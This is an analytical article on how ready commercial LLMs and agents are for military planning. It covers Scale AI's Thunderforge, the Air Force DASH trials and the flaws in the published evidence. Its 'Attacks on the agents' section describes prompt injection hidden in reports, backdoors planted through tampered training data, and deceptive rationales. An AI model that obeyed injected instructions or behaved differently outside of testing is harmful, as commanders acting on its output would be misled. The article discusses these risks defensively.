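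Scale's own advertising soon illustrated that a model that refuses fewer requests doesn't necessarily know more. An image on its website showed a user asking Defense Llama which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to flatten a reinforced concrete building "while minimizing collateral damage". The model suggested three bombs of between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) showed the exchange to munitions and targeting experts, who all found the answer useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said that the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb, and that the user had already ruled out the weapons that usually limit civilian harm by specifying a JDAM and a destroyed building. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that anyone who proposed choosing weapons this way would be "laughed out of the room". N.R.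 Jenzen-Jones, who directs a weapons research firm, thought that nonspecialists would be in more danger than experts because they are less likely to question wrong technical data.

Scale replied that the image only showed that a customized LLM can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of a deployed model. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". The reply is partly fair, because one marketing image is not a test and the critics had not used the real product. But Scale chose the example, and Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) promised "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses" at the time. Scale says it checks its military models against benchmarks it wrote for the Defense Department, but Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* gives no scores. The episode is also two years old, and Donovan's users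 can now choose newer models.

### What Thunderforge adds

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) chose Scale to lead Thunderforge in March 2025. Scale builds the agents, Microsoft supplies LLMs, and Anduril is integrating Scale's models into Lattice's modeling and simulation tools, according to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025). The first users are Indo-Pacific Command, which plans for war with China, and European Command, which plans for war with Russia. The government did not disclose what it would pay.

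Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) predicted that the LLMs would have two main jobs, extracting details from masses of reports and drafting planning documents. In its January white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), Scale AI described a more ambitious aim. The company wrote that LLMs already handle the paperwork of planning easily and that Thunderforge is for harder steps, such as developing courses of action, which are candidate plans that a staff tests and puts before a commander.

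American military staffs plan in seven steps. They receive the task, analyze the mission, develop courses of action, test them in wargames and simulations, compare them, get one approved and write the full plan. For a whole theater this can take two years. The Pentagon has hundreds of specialized simulations that could help with the testing, but most need expert operators, and a single job can take days. Scale AI says modeling is often the first thing a staff drops in a crisis. Thunderforge is meant to let planners run the simulations themselves, through three layers of software: a plain-language interface, a set of agents, and the simulations.

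### From a question to a revised plan

Scale has not published a full worked example, so this invented one shows how the layers could fit together. A planner uses the interface to ask whether the force can deliver 12,000 tonnes of fuel to two island airfields within ten days if the enemy closes the main port.

To simulate this, the agents look up the available tankers, their speeds and the unloading rates at other ports, then write a scenario file and send it to a suitable simulation. One of the first that Scale is connecting is SAFE-SiM, from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It runs faster than real time and can model a campaign from the seafloor to space, including cyber operations. Suppose it runs the scenario 200 times with different weather, breakdowns and losses, and the fuel arrives on time in 118 runs, or 59%.

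An agent reads the output and reports that most failures come from tankers queuing at the second port. Another agent sends half the cargo through a third port and starts 200 new runs, of which 164 (82%) succeed. The planner now has a better course of action and a reason it is better. They still have to find out whether the country that owns the third port would let American tankers in, which the simulation may not cover.

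With 200 runs, the 59% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the improvement to 82% is real within the simulation. More runs would shrink the margin, but they can't correct a wrong input. If an agent entered an unloading rate of 3,000 tonnes a day for a port that can handle only 1,800, every run would contain the mistake. Scale promises "validated, confidence-bound courses of action", but this refers to validation of the simulator, so someone also has to check the inputs the agents enter.

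Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge at DIU, has warned that an LLM might write a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reproduces his remarks from IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Connecting the LLM to a simulator is a good defense against that kind of error, because a simulator with a map will not let the ship through, but it is a poor defense against the unloading rate, which looks ordinary.

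Testing very many plans creates a subtler problem, because a staff that simply picks the plan with the top score will expect too much of it. Suppose agents try 100 courses of action that each have a true success rate of 60%, running each one 200 times. The best-looking plan will score about 69% through luck alone. Running that plan again with fresh random numbers before showing it to anyone corrects the error and takes little computing.

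### What exists and what is planned

In January 2026, Scale described Thunderforge as a prototype that the two commands were testing. It said agents can run simulations, summarize the results and start further runs with changed variables, and that access to all of the Pentagon's modeling tools would come "eventually". Scale said that what it calls "living plans", which would update themselves from live satellite images, intercepted signals and reports from the force, are "not yet a capability".

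Scale does not always draw that line so clearly. The same paper says in the present tense that agentic planning systems generate "multiverses" of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations, but it does not say whether any staff has run that many. A later Scale AI paper written for NATO refers to agentic systems "piloted today" in the US military, which is probably the best short description of Thunderforge's status.

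### Pacific Sentry

Thunderforge's first known trial was at Pacific Sentry, Indo-Pacific Command's annual exercise, in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. The first half took place in April 2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's requirements director, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* that in the second half the staff would combine already available reasoning models with Thunderforge's simulations and its assessment of courses of action. IEEE Spectrum reported that the command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise that June, probably Pacific Sentry, and that the project was still at an early stage.

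Neither account includes results. An exercise like this can show whether officers manage to use the software in something like their normal work, but measuring how much it helped would require a second staff to plan the same operation without it.

### The 36% finding

Scale advertises a result from such a comparison. Its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a Breaking Defense item about the same Scale eBook, reports a narrower claim. It says that in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

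Neither text names the organization or gives the number of teams, the planners' level of experience, the software version or how the work was graded. As of early December 2026, no published study of the experiment appears to exist.

The number of teams matters a great deal. Suppose planning teams typically differ by about 30% in how long they take to do the same task. A 36% gap could easily be luck with three teams on each side, but almost certainly not with 20. The quality finding is even harder to interpret, because quality can look "equal" in a trial that is too small to detect a difference. Rare errors are the main worry in war planning. If the software put a plan-wrecking mistake into one analysis in 50, a trial with ten analyses would miss the problem about 82% of the time.

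Even if the finding is right, the advertisement overstates it, because mission analysis is only one of the seven steps. If it takes up 40% of planning time, saving 36% of it cuts the total by 14.4% (0.40 × 0.36). A 100-hour job would then take 85.6 hours, while Scale's headline implies 64. "36% faster" could also mean that the teams worked at 1.36 times the usual speed, in which case mission analysis took about 26% less time and the total would fall by less than 11%.

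The other steps may get faster too. According to *Media Monitor*, agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialists needed weeks. If that holds up, it might save more time than anything in mission analysis, but it needs a separate test. Mission analysis is largely reading orders and intelligence, listing tasks and limits, and writing down assumptions. An LLM with good document search could do much of this without a simulator, so the 36% is weak evidence for the simulator that sets Thunderforge apart from Donovan.

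In *Agentic Warfare*, a policy brief on wargaming, Scale AI itself complains of "too little comparative evidence" and wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the tools. It calls credible proof of which tools improve planning "the one thing senior leaders lack today". This is good advice. The experiment behind the 36% figure seems to have had the right design, so publishing its methods would be an easy place to start.

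### Contracts and ownership

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has bought more from Scale. In September 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million that lets any part of the department order Scale's products. In May 2026 the office raised the limit to $500 million. Tadross told Bloomberg Government (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026) that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original deal, and called the new deal proof that the department is "eager to adopt this technology".

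The contract shows little more than the department's eagerness to buy. The $500 million is the most the department can order, and it may spend less. The agreement also covers much more than Donovan. The first project was a $40.7 million order for AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025), and the agreement also includes a computer vision platform, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Offices buy at prices negotiated in advance, and the central AI office can pay part of the bill, so they can try the software at little risk to their own budgets. None of the public figures separate spending on Donovan's agents from the rest.

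Meta's 49% stake doesn't measure military performance either. Meta invested in the whole company, whose largest business was training data, and did so partly to hire Wang. Because Meta makes Llama, the stake gives Scale's biggest shareholder an interest in which models Donovan's customers choose. Scale's promise to work with any provider reduces that concern, though Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) mentioned reports that big partners were pulling back after the deal. Scale AI has since appointed Francis deSouza to succeed Droege as chief executive.

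Scale has also lost military work. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave a data-labeling contract worth up to $708 million to a smaller firm, Enabled Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). Neither that loss nor the $500 million agreement shows how good Donovan's answers are. Repeat orders from planners who had used Thunderforge for a year and could have bought a rival product would be more informative, but neither Scale nor the Pentagon has published figures on those.

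## Are commercial models ready for military operations, as these firms say?

Scale AI's January 2026 white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War*, makes the boldest claim about readiness. It says that agentic systems have moved beyond research, "with mature applied technologies ready for immediate use", and that the Pentagon's main obstacle is "not primarily technical, but cultural". But the paper also concedes that standard metrics for AI reliability "remain immature" and that developers still have to earn commanders' confidence "in the coming months and years".

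Both statements can be true if "ready" means ready to try. A staff can learn a lot from a tool with an unknown error rate, as long as someone checks its output before anyone acts on it. But if the metrics are immature, the obstacle is at least partly technical, and it is reasonable for an officer to want to see error rates first.

Scale also sorts AI products into five stages. "Proven systems" already work in demanding operations. "Commodity technology" is anything a current model can do without modification, so the Pentagon should rarely pay for a custom version. "Engineering-gated" capabilities are possible in principle with today's models but need serious work on data, integration and testing. "Research-gated" ideas are one to two years beyond current science, and "long-horizon concepts" are five to ten years away.

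By these definitions, document summaries are a commodity and Thunderforge looks engineering-gated. But *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), the blog post that announced the paper, describes engineering-gated capabilities as "robust, accredited, and mission-ready". In the paper, that description fits proven systems, which are two stages further along, so someone who read only the post would think the hard engineering was finished.

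### How much to trust a general-purpose model

Other startups disagree about how much of the work a frontier model should do. Vannevar Labs, which began in open-source intelligence, builds agents on LLMs from frontier labs. At a special operations trade show in 2026, its presenter demonstrated them on a fictional evacuation of the American embassy in Lebanon. The agents took about 15 seconds to suggest ways of distracting a threat to the convoy, then assembled a targeting package that the presenter called roughly 60% complete, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Two Minutes Instead of Days* (2026). He also said that Vannevar had delivered a first working version of a chat-monitoring agent nine days after the Navy asked for one, which is impressive software development but leaves little time to find out what the agent misses.

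Smack Technologies relies much less on LLMs. Its planning product, Omega, runs on small models built for military planning, alongside classical algorithms that return the same answer every time. Chief executive Andy Markoff said any outside LLM Omega uses has a "narrowly scoped" role. Special Operations Command has agreed to pay up to $7.5 million for a prototype, and Markoff expects several services to start using Omega in the coming months, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026).

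EdgeRunner AI also sells a custom alternative called WarClaw, an agent that former military operators helped train. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) presented it as part of a trend toward smaller models, and cited research in which agents built on well-known LLMs behaved dangerously even in harmless settings. Smack and EdgeRunner profit from doubts about frontier models, and neither company's announcement included test results. Anthropic sells a frontier model, so it had less to gain when Amodei said in February 2026 that such models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

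### The Air Force experiments

The most useful public numbers come from the Air Force's DASH series, in which software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one narrow part of battle management. In July 2025, DASH-2 tested tools for choosing the aircraft and weapon to use against an already identified target. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the software's plans would not have worked.

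The mistakes were subtle. For example, Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the mistakes on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, was more positive. He said the software made errors about as often as people did, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one vendor's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that two vendors each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, of which about 90 would be invalid at a 70% success rate. Nobody will read 300 options in a battle, so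 how often the top two or three are sound matters far more. The Air Force hasn't published that figure.

The software did much better in DASH-3, held that September. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems ranging from a routine airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. They typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the AI tools were up to 90% faster and that 97% of the options from the best of them were viable and tactically valid. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

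He then gave most of the caveats himself, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. The company that scored 97% had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could read. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

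The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance, and the best human crew presumably beat 48% too. The published accounts don't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the 97%. If it was 29 good plans out of 30, the tool's true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to nearly 100%. Even the bottom of that range is far above 48%, so the software probably outperformed these people on these problems.

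A bigger gap is that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH-3 therefore barely tested the kind of mistake that DASH-2 had exposed. The Air Force also kept the companies anonymous and did not say which tools used LLMs. The results are good evidence that software can draft tactical plans, but weaker evidence that a commercial frontier model can.

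In May 2026, a follow-up experiment linked three tools to identify objects, match them with weapons or other capabilities, and generate courses of action. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later sprint, describes faster work and a lighter mental load but gives no accuracy figures.

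Accuracy matters more as the chains get longer, because each step adds another chance of error. If a job has ten independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all ten succeed only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If checks between steps catch and correct half the errors, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the whole chain succeeds about 90% of the time. But real errors are often not independent. If several agents read the same outdated map, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and an agent that checks another's work may see nothing wrong.

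### Fourteen students against two

The Army's Command and General Staff College tested LLMs more directly, on mission analysis, the planning step in Scale's 36% claim. A staff of 14 students worked mostly by hand, while two other students built agents on a Palantir platform using models equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) reports that the staff needed about five hours and the pair needed two, including an hour to set up the agents. The staff therefore used roughly 70 person-hours, compared with four for the pair.

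Weist and Kepley rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the staff's overall, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. The intelligence section scored 30% because the agents could describe terrain and enemy positions but could not draw the maps. The agents' problem and mission statements, however, were clearer and more concise than the students'.

This was one trial with one team on each side, and the article mentions no independent graders. The scoring also treats the human briefing as perfect, so it can't detect a mistake that both teams made. Newer models would probably do better, especially with graphics. The most worrying flaw was that the agents left out elements such as risk assessments, because a tired commander might not notice that omission as readily as a missing map. Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in the instructions.

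### What general benchmarks miss

AI labs usually advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but those scores only partly predict how well military products will work. A test of general knowledge measures what a model remembers, whereas Scale AI's Donovan gives the model documents to consult. Such a test also leaves out difficulties of military work, such as stale data, broken connections and an enemy who wants the model to be wrong. Scale complains that most benchmarks test LLMs "in the abstract", not as part of a system in the field, and wants the Pentagon to fund new tests of how agents handle novelty and recover from faults. Scale adds that AI models, unlike traditional software, are not deterministic. A model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time, so careful testers ask each question more than once.

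### In the loop or on the loop

Scale argues that having a human in the loop slows everything down, and that commanders should move "on the loop", setting goals and limits instead of approving each action. Its best examples are the Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx air defense systems, which can already engage incoming threats faster than any chain of command could. Scale adds that a system cut off from communications may have to act without human supervision.

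Scale thinks high autonomy for AI may be justified where an action is urgent, tightly bounded or largely reversible. But it says individual targeting, urban operations and moves that could escalate a war "will likely demand direct human decision", even if that takes longer.

This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the air defense examples don't support much autonomy in planning. A missile may arrive in seconds, whereas a theater plan can take two years, so someone usually has time to read it. Scale's idea of being "on the loop" in planning also gives the AI less autonomy than the term suggests. The commander still receives courses of action and chooses one, which most people would call being in the loop.

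The harder problem is whether the person can check the plans properly. If checking a course of action takes two minutes, reviewing the ten that DASH-2's software wrote in eight seconds would take 20 minutes, longer than people needed to write three of their own. A commander could save time by reviewing only the top three, but would then be trusting the software's ranking.

Reading the software's stated reasons may not help reviewers catch its errors much. DASH-2's tools often explained their rankings, which gave the battle managers more confidence. Scale's white paper warns against relying on a model's stated reasoning because "a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error". Yet it also lists chain-of-thought reasoning, a model's written account of its steps, among the features that make Scale's alerting system a "trusted partner". The warning is the better advice, and it would be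 safer for reviewers to check the inputs and rerun the simulation than to judge how sensible the explanation sounds.

### Attacks on the agents

In all of the experiments above, nobody was trying to fool the tools. Scale expects enemies to attack agents in several ways. They could hide instructions in a report or web page that an agent reads, since LLMs don't reliably distinguish information from commands. They could tamper with training data or software components before delivery, so that a system behaves normally in tests and fails under particular conditions. They could also use decoys and false signals to make a real threat look harmless. Any of these attacks is more serious if the agent can direct sensors or draft orders, because it may then act on a wrong answer.

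Scale sensibly proposes that developers test their systems by attacking them throughout their service life, track where important data came from, give each agent only the access it needs, and require approval before an agent uses risky tools. It also recommends that monitors look for odd behavior and that people be able to carry on when the agents fail. Smack says that it checks new data before any model learns from it, and that Omega can keep working without a cloud connection.

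The access rule will be hard to follow. Elsewhere in the paper, Scale writes that combat power comes from giving agents "as much operational and historical data as possible", and that the Pentagon will need different network security to allow it. More data makes an agent more useful but also gives an attacker more places to plant something and more to steal. The Army's 2025 security memo on the prototype built around Lattice shows that access controls can be weak even without an agent. The fallback to human control also has a drawback, because a staff that rarely plans by hand will get worse at it. Weist and Kepley acknowledge this risk but think good training can prevent it.

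### Summarizing, planning, alerting and targeting

Commercial models are ready to summarize and search documents if someone who knows the subject checks anything important. The staff college result supports this, as does Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, who said in November 2026 that AI helps with research and querying data. But he also said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", despite repeated promises (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Condensing twenty reports about a port is a different task from deciding whether the activity there means an invasion. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, likewise described AI as augmentation, "not a replacement".

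The models are ready to write first drafts of plans and suggest options that a staff might have missed. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", which seems fair. Nobody has shown publicly that a commercial model can produce a complete plan that needs no revision.

Alerting is harder to judge because Scale's paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the agents it is developing, which combine warnings from many sensors, rank them and point other sensors at the likely threats. The paper does describe a good test of older, specialized software. In 2020, a Pentagon AI office tried computer vision on security cameras and found it at least as good as human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but far worse at dawn and dusk. The office advised bases to halve the number of guards when the software worked well, and to use full staffing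 and even switch the software off at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather. Alerting agents need equally specific limits before anyone lets them decide which warnings a watch officer sees, because officers may never check a warning that is ranked too low.

Recognition is the most mature part of targeting. Damchik said automated target recognition had "really earned its place" in Army intelligence. This mainly uses specialized vision software, although he gave large language models some of the credit. In the Maven Smart System, vision models draw boxes around possible targets in live video, and a person can select one and compare the available weapons, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Recognizing a truck doesn't establish that destroying it is lawful. Vannevar's demonstration drew on location data from advertising exchanges, which can place a phone near a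 meeting without proving who was carrying it.

General-purpose models may be useful for gathering information about a target, but none of the Air Force or Army tests measured how often a model would choose the wrong target. In June 2026 the Department of War nevertheless announced Agent Network, a tool that scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options "within seconds". The department says the tool does not select or strike targets on its own. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. How well a commander's decision guards against wrong targets will depend on how many options arrive in an hour and how long the commander spends on each.
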